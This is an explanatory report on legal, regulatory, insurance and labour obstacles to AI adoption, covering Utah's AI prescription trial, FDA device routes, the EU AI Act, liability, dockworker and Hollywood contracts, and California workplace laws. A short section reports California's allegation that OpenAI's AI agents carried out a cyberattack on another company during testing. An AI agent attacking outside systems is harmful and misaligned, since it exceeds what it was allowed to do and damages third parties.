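Rules that reserve legal advice for lawyers restrict other people as well as AI. Upsolve, a New York non-profit, wanted to train non-lawyer volunteers to give free advice on answering debt suits. A federal judge temporarily shielded the volunteers from prosecution in 2022, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2025. Most people sued by debt collectors have no lawyer, so without a volunteer or a chatbot they often get no advice.

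A lawyer's signature on a court filing gives the court someone to hold responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The signature requirement had not made either lawyer check the citations before filing.

### Protecting the public or protecting the profession

One reason to leave prescribing to professionals is that patients may not know a prescription was wrong until it harms them. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal calls for clinical judgement, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit. A fault in a widely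 used AI system could also endanger more patients than one careless doctor, because it could affect everyone who uses the system.

Utah's experience so far partly supports both sides. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but outside testers who deliberately tried to make the system misbehave had found weaknesses. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. Doctors approved every renewal during those three months, so the results cannot show how safe the system would be without them. The state later removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, which suggests some of the doctors' worries were justified.

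Keeping AI out can also make it harder for patients to get care. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, notes that provider shortages and high costs can prevent people from renewing prescriptions. Most Utah counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, so a rule that protects patients from bad AI therapy may leave some of them without any therapy.

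Critics suspect that professions defend these rules to protect their incomes. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, whose model bill many of the state licensing proposals follow, told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. His institute has interests of its own, since its founder also co-founded Palantir, an AI software company. The Illinois law's supporters provide better evidence. The Act's purpose clause mentions only protecting the public, but an official description quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) lists "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers among its aims.

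A rule can serve both purposes, so motives alone do not show whether it is a good one. A more useful test is whether the rule would change if AI proved safe. Utah's phases are meant to relax review as evidence accumulates, although the state can also raise the requirements. The Illinois Act has no such mechanism, so even a system that outperformed therapists in every trial would remain illegal until the legislature changed the law.

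Professions can also influence the rules through the boards that enforce them, because states usually fill those boards with members of the profession, who understand the work but also compete with the people they regulate. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board when it sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the complaints that prompted the letters were about the newcomers' low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the profession can be liable under competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

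Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board, all doctors or physician assistants, signed a letter on April 20, 2026 recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. The state refused the next day, pointing out that the board's role was advisory. The board's opposition has since won it a working group that comments on new proposals. A profession's power to delay AI may therefore depend more on whether its board can make binding decisions than on how strongly its members object.

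Some ways of protecting customers do not require reserving work for people. R Street proposes private certification, under which anyone could offer a service and customers could look for a seal of quality. Consumer law can also punish false claims. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 after alleging that it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. But such penalties come after customers have relied on the product, and they cannot undo the harm from a lost court case or a dangerous prescription.

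### Licensing and displaced workers

Licensing also restricts the jobs that people can move into when AI takes over their work. Research summarised by R Street finds that licence requirements make employed and unemployed people less likely to enter a new occupation. They also discourage moves between states, since many licences are valid only in the state that issued them. A bookkeeper who lost her job to AI might make a good physical therapist, but she would need years of training before she could earn anything as one.

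Another study in R Street's summary found that industrial robots made it harder for workers to move up the income ladder, and that looser licensing could offset more than 90% of that effect. Places with looser licensing may differ in other ways that help workers, and factory workers displaced by robots may have different options from office workers displaced by AI. The study measured workers' incomes, so it doesn't show how much licensing delays the adoption of AI.

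Licensing could lengthen the delay indirectly. If licences close off many of the jobs that AI cannot yet do, workers in unlicensed occupations have more reason to fight for the jobs they already hold. English farm labourers seem to have had more reason to do so in 1830 in places where other work was scarce.

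## Approval, liability and legal uncertainty

Many laws allow AI to do a task but make it slower, more expensive or riskier to adopt. A developer may need a regulator's approval before it can sell a system. A firm that uses the system may have to pay for any harm the system causes, and may not know what the rules will be in two years. A company can often overcome these obstacles if AI saves enough to justify the time and expense, but it cannot do the same with a ban such as the one on AI therapy in Illinois.

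### An AI medical device at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose or treat disease. Suppose a company develops a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays. The company looks for a similar device already on the market, called a predicate, and tests its program, usually on stored images. It then submits a 510(k) notification to show that the program is substantially equivalent to the predicate. Reviewers may ask for more data. If they agree that the two are substantially equivalent, the company can start selling the program.

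A company whose device has no predicate, meaning a similar device already legally on the market, can ask the FDA to create a new category for it through De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective.

| Route | Type of device | Share of AI authorisations to June 2026 | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already on the market | 96.2% | 134 days |
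| De Novo | New, with low to moderate risk | 2.5% | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | High risk | 1.3% | 349 days |

The shares come from *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026), which analysed all 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices. The times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which covered the 952 devices listed by November 2024. Only four of those devices went through premarket approval, so the median for that route is rough. Individual 510(k) reviews took from 7 to 722 days.

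AI devices wait only a little longer for FDA clearance than others. BCG, a consultancy, found that the median 510(k) clearance between 2010 and 2024 took 133 days for AI devices and 106 days for comparable devices without AI. It attributes the difference partly to a shortage of FDA staff who can assess software. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* puts the 2025 median for AI devices at 142 days. The number of AI devices has still grown. Alshahrani counted 18 authorisations in 2016 and 335 in 2025, although authorisations show only what companies may sell, not how much doctors use it.

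For devices like these, a review of four or five months can explain only a small part of a years-long delay in adoption. But review times do not include the months or years companies spend collecting evidence beforehand, or account for products they abandoned because approval looked too difficult. Updates can also require a new review. The FDA lets companies obtain advance approval for a plan of specified changes, but replacing the underlying AI model may change a product in ways the plan did not cover. A developer that could switch to a better model every few months may therefore have to keep selling an old one.

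Approval would probably be much harder to get for AI workers. For now, a company with an AI doctor has no similar authorised device to point to and no settled test to prepare for. Three quarters of the authorised devices are for radiology, and most do one narrow task. As of September 2026, none used generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA was still working out how to assess such devices, and invited comments on a discussion paper until October 19, 2026. One idea in the paper is to test an AI system's competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify.

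The first successful applicant could shorten the wait for later ones. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants for AI devices created product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices through the faster 510(k) route. Access to that faster route also gives each company a reason to let a competitor go first and pay for the evidence.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

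The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends checks before sale to AI used in many kinds of work that have never had a regulator like the FDA. It classifies systems mainly by their use. Software that screens job applicants, monitors employees or helps decide whom to promote or dismiss is high-risk. So is software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, unless a bank uses it to detect fraud. In health, high-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients or set the price of a person's health insurance, and AI in medical devices that already need an outside assessment.

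Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must identify and reduce the risks, check the training data for errors and bias, write detailed technical documentation, and make the system keep logs automatically. A person must also be able to monitor, override and stop the system. Developers of hiring and credit software can assess their own compliance, but most medical devices that use AI need an independent assessor.

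Firms that use the systems also have duties. An employer must assign trained people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before introducing it in the workplace. Before using credit software, a lender must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant can demand an explanation of AI's role in the decision. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

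The AI Act does not require a person to approve every decision, so it does not by itself limit output to the speed of human review. But EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, so a bank may still need staff to review loan applications that its software rejects.

Most of the high-risk rules have yet to take effect, so it is too early to measure how much they slow adoption. The original deadlines were August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, largely because the technical standards for compliance were late. The rules may speed up some sales, because a system on the market before the deadline generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The same exemption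 gives developers a reason not to improve those systems afterwards.

### Who pays when an AI worker makes a mistake

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed. Firms elsewhere can usually expect the same result, because a chatbot has no money and cannot be sued, so customers sue the business that uses it.

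A business that replaces an outside professional with AI may also find it harder to recover losses caused by errors. Suppose a bookkeeping firm makes an error that costs a business $200,000. The business can sue the firm, which probably has insurance for professional mistakes. If an AI bookkeeper makes the same error, the business must seek compensation from the software company, whose contract may limit its liability to a year's fees. If those fees are $5,000, the business would bear at least $195,000 of the loss.

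It is not yet clear how often people will be able to recover money from AI developers. In American product liability law, someone who blames a product's design often has to show that a safer design was feasible. Developers may argue that this test does not fit a language model, since nobody can trace a particular answer to specific programming, according to the National Law Review. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* says *Winters v. OpenAI* will test whether product liability and state licensing laws apply to how a company designs and deploys a chatbot. In another case, a California business owner is suing OpenAI over confidentiality agreements that ChatGPT allegedly got wrong (Daily Journal, *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, 2026).

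From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that explicitly cover software. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as a fine for an incorrect tax return. They would therefore not cover many of the mistakes an AI could make in office work.

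Firms normally insure against rare but expensive mistakes, but some insurers are withdrawing that option for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

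Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 human bookkeepers can expect their mistakes to be spread over time and pay the claims out of each year's premiums. If 10,000 firms use the same AI bookkeeper, one faulty update could produce 10,000 claims in a week.

An insurance exclusion can stop a firm from adopting AI even when the AI would save it money on average. Suppose an AI worker saves a firm $30,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of making an error that costs $1 million. The average loss is $10,000 a year. If an insurer covered the risk for $15,000 a year, the firm would still gain $15,000 a year. Without insurance, the firm would have nearly a 10% chance of losing $1 million at least once in ten years. That loss would bankrupt many small firms, though a large one could survive it.

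Insurers could also make AI easier to adopt. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised, and newer firms specialise in insuring AI. An insurer that tests a system before covering it gives customers some reassurance about its quality before a regulator has assessed it. But insurers need a record of past claims to set prices, and no such record exists for a new kind of AI worker.

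### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over security incidents during the company's testing of AI models, including a cyberattack by its AI agents on another company. The defendants are all OpenAI entities, so any consequences for firms that use its products are indirect.

States may not need AI laws to bring such cases. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely the company supervised its experiments. A bank could face a similar accusation if it promised customers that people would oversee its AI agents and nobody did.

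California also argues in its complaint that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models could behave unpredictably and destructively. If courts accept that argument, a firm whose AI agent damages somebody else's computers may struggle to show that it could not have foreseen the damage. Firms might respond by giving agents less access to their systems or paying people to supervise them, and either would reduce the savings from AI. California has yet to prove its allegations, and a ruling on OpenAI's testing might not clarify liability for ordinary business use.

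### Waiting for the rules to become clear

A firm unsure what the law will be may do better to wait, even if buying AI now would be profitable on average. Suppose hiring software costs $100,000 to install and saves $40,000 a year for five years, but there is a 50% chance that a new rule will make it unusable after the first year. If the firm buys now, it gains $100,000 if the rule is not adopted and loses $60,000 if it is, for an average gain of $20,000. If the firm waits a year to find out, it gains $60,000 if the rule is not adopted, because it misses a year of savings, and loses nothing if it is, for an average gain of $30,000.

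The result depends on how much money the firm would lose if it had to stop. If installation cost only $20,000, buying now would bring an average gain of $100,000, compared with $70,000 from waiting. Uncertainty should therefore delay a chatbot subscription much less than redesigning a department around AI workers.

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tested how managers react to information about regulation. In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 American managers at health care, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. Everyone first read a paragraph about the benefits that early adopters of AI were reporting. A control group then read about the challenges of using AI, including bias and safety, with no mention of regulation, while the other managers each read one of four texts about the law. All of them were then asked how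 many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, from zero to ten or more, and the average answer was 3.4.

| Text that managers read | Difference from the control group in planned AI uses |
|---|---|
| A proposed general law requiring firms to disclose how their AI works and what effects it has | −0.55 (16%) |
| The approach of the federal agency that regulates the manager's own industry | −0.39 (11%), which could be due to chance |
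| Existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights | −0.62 (18%) |
| California's data privacy law | −0.44 (13%) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that rules from an industry's own agency discourage adoption less than a general AI law. The evidence is weak because the gap between the two estimates is small enough to be due to chance. The agency texts also differed in substance; the one for transport managers described a regulator trying to remove barriers to driverless vehicles.

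Managers at firms with revenue below $10 million planned roughly a fifth fewer uses of AI after reading any of the four texts. The estimates for larger firms were also negative, but all of them could be due to chance. This fits the idea that large firms can spread legal and compliance costs over more business. However, for the texts on the general law and on existing laws, the difference between small and large firms could also be due to chance.

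Some managers may have been reacting to a law that would not have applied to them. The proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, covered only firms with annual receipts of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers. The text they read did not mention those limits, so managers of small firms could not have known from it that most of them would be exempt. They also read that the law was expected in 2020, but Congress never passed it. A proposal can therefore delay adoption even if it never becomes law, including at firms it was never meant to cover.

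The experiment measured managers' intentions a few minutes after they had read a short text, so any caution it prompted may not have lasted. The managers did not plan to spend significantly less on AI overall. Those who read about the general law assigned about three percentage points more of their AI budget to developing a strategy, and less to training staff. This suggests that some meant to delay using AI while they planned, rather than reject it. The survey predates ChatGPT, and managers now have far more experience with AI and face more pressure from competitors to use it.

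### Whether clear rules speed adoption

The same researchers argue in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* that clear rules for each sector could encourage firms that have not yet adopted AI, because they would know the cost of complying from the start. Their experiment offers some support. Managers who read about existing laws cut their plans about as much as those who read about a new one, perhaps because they were unsure how the existing laws applied to AI. But they may simply have disliked the risk of a lawsuit, in which case a clear rule that made them liable would also put them off.

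Clarity also helps adoption only if the rule allows the technology. The firm considering the hiring software would buy it immediately if it knew no rule was coming, but never if it knew the rule would take effect before installation. The Illinois ban on AI therapy is fairly clear to therapists, and it stops them from using AI for therapy.

The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from older technology in American health care, and it is mixed. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that state privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by about 24%, partly because hospitals gain less from electronic records when they cannot easily share them. Idris Adjerid and colleagues later found that privacy laws alone tended to hold back the networks through which hospitals exchange records, but that more networks developed in states that both required patients' consent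 and offered financial incentives. The consent rules may have reassured patients, but the subsidies make it hard to tell how much that reassurance helped.

Firms disagree about whether AI should be regulated. *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), a survey of managers in Danish firms, found that managers who saw risks in AI were more likely to support regulating it, while firms with extensive AI experience were more likely to oppose regulation. Regulation might therefore encourage cautious firms to start using AI while slowing the firms that already use it most, though managers who support regulation will not necessarily buy AI once the rules are in place.

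Approval can give buyers confidence only if it provides useful information about the product. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices on the FDA's list. Only 368 had public summaries describing how the company had studied the device, and six of those studies were randomised trials, the most reliable way to test whether a device helps patients. A hospital may still have to run its own trial to find out whether a cleared device will improve its patients' health.

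## Opposition from workers and their unions

Workers can delay the adoption of AI even where the law allows it and an insurer will cover it. A union can negotiate or strike for a contract that restricts what an employer may automate. It can also lobby for laws that protect non-union workers. Even workers without a union can ignore a new system or use it half-heartedly.

A contract binds only the employers that signed it, and it usually expires within a few years. Strikers lose their wages, so a strike works best when each day costs the employer far more than it costs them. A law covers a whole state or country and lasts until the legislature changes it. Workers give up the least by resisting quietly, but this works only if managers don't notice or don't mind.

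### The American dockworkers' contract

In October 2024, dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. They wanted higher pay and protection from driverless trucks, automated cranes and automated gates, according to Fortune (2024).

The strike won a 62% pay rise over six years but left automation unsettled. Talks broke down in November after the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), proposed wording on semi-automated equipment. According to the Journal of Commerce (2024), the union said this would eliminate jobs, while the employers accused the union of trying to move the industry backward. President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders in December and publicly opposed port automation. The two sides settled in January 2025, shortly before a second strike deadline.

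USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* runs until September 30, 2030. Its main rules on technology are as follows.

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| New remotely operated cranes in the container yard | Allowed, but an operator must control how they move cargo for ships and trucks, with at least one operator per crane when the yard serves both at once |
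| Other new equipment or software | Allowed once the employer and union agree on staffing, or an arbitrator decides |
| Minor technology that does not change jobs, staffing or hours | Allowed if the union and employer heads of a joint committee agree |

A terminal that wants AI software to do the work of clerks who record containers at the gate must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee can't settle it, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator has 30 days to decide after the hearings end. The procedure could take seven months plus the hearings, and the terminal may not buy the software until it is over. The result applies only to that terminal.

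The previous contract ruled out semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree" on staffing and protections, which appeared to give the union a veto. Under the new contract, an employer still gets a decision if the union does not agree. The union therefore seems to have accepted a limit on how long it can object to semi-automated equipment. Its president, Harold Daggett, said the deal provided "full protections against automation", but The Maritime Executive noted press reports of a compromise.

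The staffing rules may matter more than the ban on full automation, which a terminal could arguably satisfy by keeping a few people in a control room. If one remote operator could safely supervise five yard cranes, a terminal with 20 new cranes would need only four operators, but the contract requires 20 when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. The cranes may still be worth buying because they stack containers more densely, but they save much less labour.

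A terminal that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about the basic pay of 34 dockworkers on the current top rate of $54 an hour, so a terminal that could cut more than 34 jobs by breaking the rules might prefer to pay. The union may also withhold labour if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, which is a stronger penalty.

The contract may delay automation until 2030 and then make employers push harder for it, because the pay rise increases how much they would save. The top basic rate was $39 an hour before the strike and will reach $63 in October 2029. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that is an increase from $78,000 to $126,000, so replacing that worker with a machine will save $48,000 a year more than before.

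It is hard to say how much faster the ports would have automated without the union. Fortune (2025) reports that employers argue American ports have fallen behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore. But employers on the Pacific coast, where dockworkers belong to a different union, won the right to automate in 2008, and only a few terminals there have automated their yards. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Some terminals would therefore probably have kept their crane operators even without the union.

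### Why dockworkers have so much power

The contract covers only about 24,000 employees at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. Working at ports gives them power because keeping a ship waiting to unload is expensive and few other ports can take its cargo at short notice.

Even a small group of workers can have considerable bargaining power. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a new contract. They make up about 2% of the ports' workers, but they control who enters the terminals. Their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026).

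Few office workers can disrupt a business quickly by striking. If a firm's bookkeepers strike, customers may not notice for weeks. And if an AI system can do much of the bookkeeping, the firm can use it to keep the accounts going during the strike. AI therefore weakens strikes by the workers it can most easily replace, so they would do better to negotiate restrictions before it can do their jobs.

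### Hollywood's rules on pay and consent

American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118. Neither union won a ban on AI. Under the writers' contract, AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work, and studios must disclose any such text they give to writers. Studios cannot force writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees.

These rules reduce what a studio can save by using AI. Suppose a writer earns $100,000 for a first script and $40,000 for rewriting an existing one. Without the rules, a studio could have AI write the first script and hire a writer to rewrite it, saving $60,000. Under the contract, the AI script does not count as an earlier writer's work, so the studio cannot pay the writer the lower rewrite rate. AI can still save time, but the studio has much less reason to use it to cut writers' pay.

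Actors won the right to refuse digital copies of themselves and to be paid when they agree to them. Studios that wanted to use wholly synthetic performers had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. According to Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, the actors approved a new contract in June 2026 with further protections against synthetic performers, this time without a strike. More than 90% of the votes were in favour, though only about 19% of eligible members voted. The writers had approved their own deal in April.

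Both deals last four years instead of the usual three. The studios wanted the extra year for stability, and the actors' union agreed only after employers made it worthwhile for members, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). But AI will change a great deal in four years, and rules written for the systems of early 2026 may not suit later ones.

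Hollywood's unions are also more exposed to competition than the dockworkers' union. A retailer in New Jersey cannot easily import goods without using a port, but viewers can watch videos from companies that never signed a union contract. If those companies make popular films with AI, union contracts will protect writers and actors only in a shrinking part of the industry.

### Works councils in Germany

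In Germany, employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which has legal rights to be informed and consulted, and to decide some questions jointly with the employer. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any technology that can monitor them, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. Since most workplace AI records what its users do, the rule covers much of it.

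If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. As on the American docks, the employer eventually gets an answer but may wait months for it. A 2021 law made it easier for councils to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess AI.

These rights have limits. In 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see how they used it. A works council also cannot forbid an employer to replace people with AI, but in larger workplaces it can usually demand compensation for those who lose their jobs, which makes replacement more expensive.

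Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes used a 2016 survey of German workplaces and found that those with works councils had less digital technology than similar workplaces without them. But councils seemed to encourage technology where many employees did physically demanding work, perhaps because machines could take over the hardest tasks. Other differences between the workplaces may explain these results, and the survey predates generative AI. If the pattern holds, councils may welcome an AI system that takes over tedious paperwork but resist one that does the interesting part of the job.

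### Few union members in the most exposed jobs

About 10% of American employees belong to a union, but only about 6% of those in the private sector do, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Union contracts cover about one percentage point more, because they also protect some non-members. Membership is lowest in many of the jobs where AI can already do the most. Only around 3% or 4% of computing and sales workers are members, as are under 10% of office and administrative staff, a group that includes the heavily unionised postal clerks. But about a third of teachers and librarians belong to a union.

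Contract clauses and strikes can directly delay AI in only a small part of American office work. A bookkeeping firm without a union can replace its staff as soon as it finds a system it trusts. Non-union firms may sometimes treat staff better to keep a union out, but there is little sign so far that this has made them cautious about AI.

High union membership does not always slow the adoption of AI, and what a union stands to lose probably matters more than its size. About two thirds of employees in Sweden and Denmark belong to unions, yet Cette and colleagues found that firms there were among the most likely in Europe to use several kinds of AI. Both countries are rich and have highly skilled workforces, which may explain much of their lead. Both also give relatively generous support to people who lose their jobs, so their unions may have less reason to defend particular jobs.

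### California's workplace AI laws

Unions with few private-sector members can still protect private-sector workers by changing the law. In 2026, California's unions pressed Governor Gavin Newsom to sign nine AI bills and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers, as Johnson reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). The year before, he had vetoed several union-backed AI bills.

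The table shows the main AI laws on the list published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which includes some that Newsom signed earlier in September.

| Law | Main requirement | Does it keep work for people? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 928 | California State University may not replace its faculty with AI | Yes |
| AB 2148 | Public school employees and contractors must be people | Yes |
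| AB 1979 | Licensed professionals must make the decisions in clinical care | Yes, but AI can do much of the preparation |
| AB 1609 | Businesses must provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request | Partly, depending on how many customers ask |
| SB 947 | Employers may not fire or discipline workers with AI without human oversight and other evidence | Only the manager's part in the decision |
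| SB 951 | Layoff notices must say which work AI will take over | No |
| AB 1331 and AB 1883 | Employers may not use AI surveillance in bathrooms or AI that infers workers' emotions | No |

Teachers and university faculty have the clearest protections against replacement by AI. Their unions are strong, and a public school is unlikely to lose pupils to a cheaper competitor that uses AI. Most private-sector workers gained protection against being supervised by AI. For example, an employer may not let software fire a bookkeeper, but a human manager can fire the bookkeeper and give the work to software.

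California's SB 951 lost much of its original content as it moved through the legislature. The March 2026 version, analysed by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026), would have required 90 days' notice before AI replaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Employers with at least 100 workers could not have dismissed the affected staff during that time. Larger employers would also have had to let them bid first for other jobs.

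The final law only adds information to notices that employers already had to send, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The 60-day notice period and the size thresholds are unchanged. Suppose a company with 200 employees replaces 40 of them with AI but keeps the office open. The March version would have required it to keep them for another 90 days, but the final law does not require it to send a notice, because the existing rules start at 50 layoffs within 30 days. Even the March version would have delayed each round of layoffs by only 90 days.

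SB 947 also became narrower, dropping a requirement to notify workers in advance that Newsom had criticised when he vetoed an earlier version in 2025, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. Newsom's possible presidential campaign probably helped the unions, but so did their willingness to accept weaker bills. Governors of other states may have less to gain from signing similar bills.

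### Unions that benefit from AI

Some unions support the AI industry because it employs their members. Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers build the data centres that AI runs on, and AI is much further from being able to do their work than from being able to do office work such as bookkeeping. North America's Building Trades Unions, which represents many of these workers, has backed data centre construction. A union federation taking a position on AI may therefore have to balance the interests of members whose work depends on the industry against those of members who could lose their jobs to AI.

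Unions can also support AI as a tool while opposing it as a replacement. In 2025, the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to teach its members to use AI. Its California affiliate sponsored AB 2148, the law that requires school employees to be people. The two positions are compatible because teachers have less to fear from learning to use AI well if their school cannot replace them with it.

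### Quiet resistance inside firms

Quiet resistance is hard to measure because workers can ignore software without telling anyone. In 2025, Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published a survey in which 31% of employees admitted to undermining their employer's AI strategy. Its definition included refusing to use AI tools, so the figure may count employees who tried a tool, found it useless and stopped, which is hardly sabotage. Writer also has an interest in blaming users for disappointing results, since it sells AI.

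Many people who do not use AI simply lack training or permission. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in occupations where ChatGPT could be useful and linked their answers to official employment records. Workers often thought ChatGPT could save them a lot of time, but employers' restrictions and a lack of training kept many from using it. In a later survey, 83% of workers used AI chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where they did not. Employers that encourage AI may also have more suitable work for it, so encouragement probably does not explain the whole gap.

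An experiment in football factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, suggests how workers' self-interest can delay the use of new technology. David Atkin, Azam Chaudhry and colleagues gave manufacturers a cutting tool that wasted less material, but more than a year later few were using it. The factories paid most cutters by the piece, and the tool slowed them down at first, so they would earn less while the owner kept the savings. Some cutters told owners that the tool did not work well. The researchers then offered workers at some factories about a month's pay for showing that they could use the tool, and more of those factories adopted it.

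The tool was the same before and after the payment, so its quality cannot explain the change. An owner who had relied on the cutters' opinion would have concluded that the technology was bad. Firms that test AI also often depend on reports from staff who could lose out if it succeeds. Middle managers have a conflict of interest if their pay and status depend on how many people they supervise, though there is little direct evidence on how often this leads them to obstruct AI.

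Managers can also resist without fearing for their jobs. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, but the people hired by managers who overruled it more often left sooner. Those hires should have stayed longer if the managers had known something useful that the test missed, so the result suggests that the managers trusted their own judgement too much.

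Comparing results like this is a good way to tell sound complaints from resistance. Staff are correcting a bad tool if work improves when they overrule the software. If it gets worse, the cause could as easily be pride, habit or poor training as fear of losing a job.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI system read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the radiologists in their experiment. Showing radiologists the system's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists use AI in an American hospital. In two of the three specialities they studied, doctors mostly disregarded the AI's results because they could not find out why its results differed from their own judgments. A doctor who is responsible for a diagnosis has good reason to be wary of an answer nobody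 can explain, even if it is usually right.

Quiet resistance may matter most while a firm is preparing to use an AI worker. Staff have to explain how they do the job, including exceptions that nobody wrote down, and correct the system's early mistakes. Those who expect to lose their jobs afterwards have little reason to do this well. Once the AI worker can do the whole job, its success depends much less on staff cooperation.

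### Whether consultation speeds adoption

Unions argue that bargaining produces better systems because workers know where the software fails. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her to struggle with software that scores her empathy. A manager who saw only the scores might have concluded that she was unkind to patients. If staff can challenge such a system before the company relies on it, it may cost less to fix and staff may trust it more.

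Giving people some control can make them more willing to use an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them a statistical model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust the forecasts slightly. The participants had no jobs at stake, so the result applies more directly to distrust of software than to fear of being replaced.

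Studies of workplaces give some support to the unions' argument. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analytics, the opposite of the general pattern in the German survey. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 German reform that no longer required some newly founded companies to have workers' representatives on their boards. Companies still subject to the requirement invested at least as much as exempt companies. Sharing power with workers need not reduce investment, but board members have less control over a particular piece of software than a works council or a strong union does.

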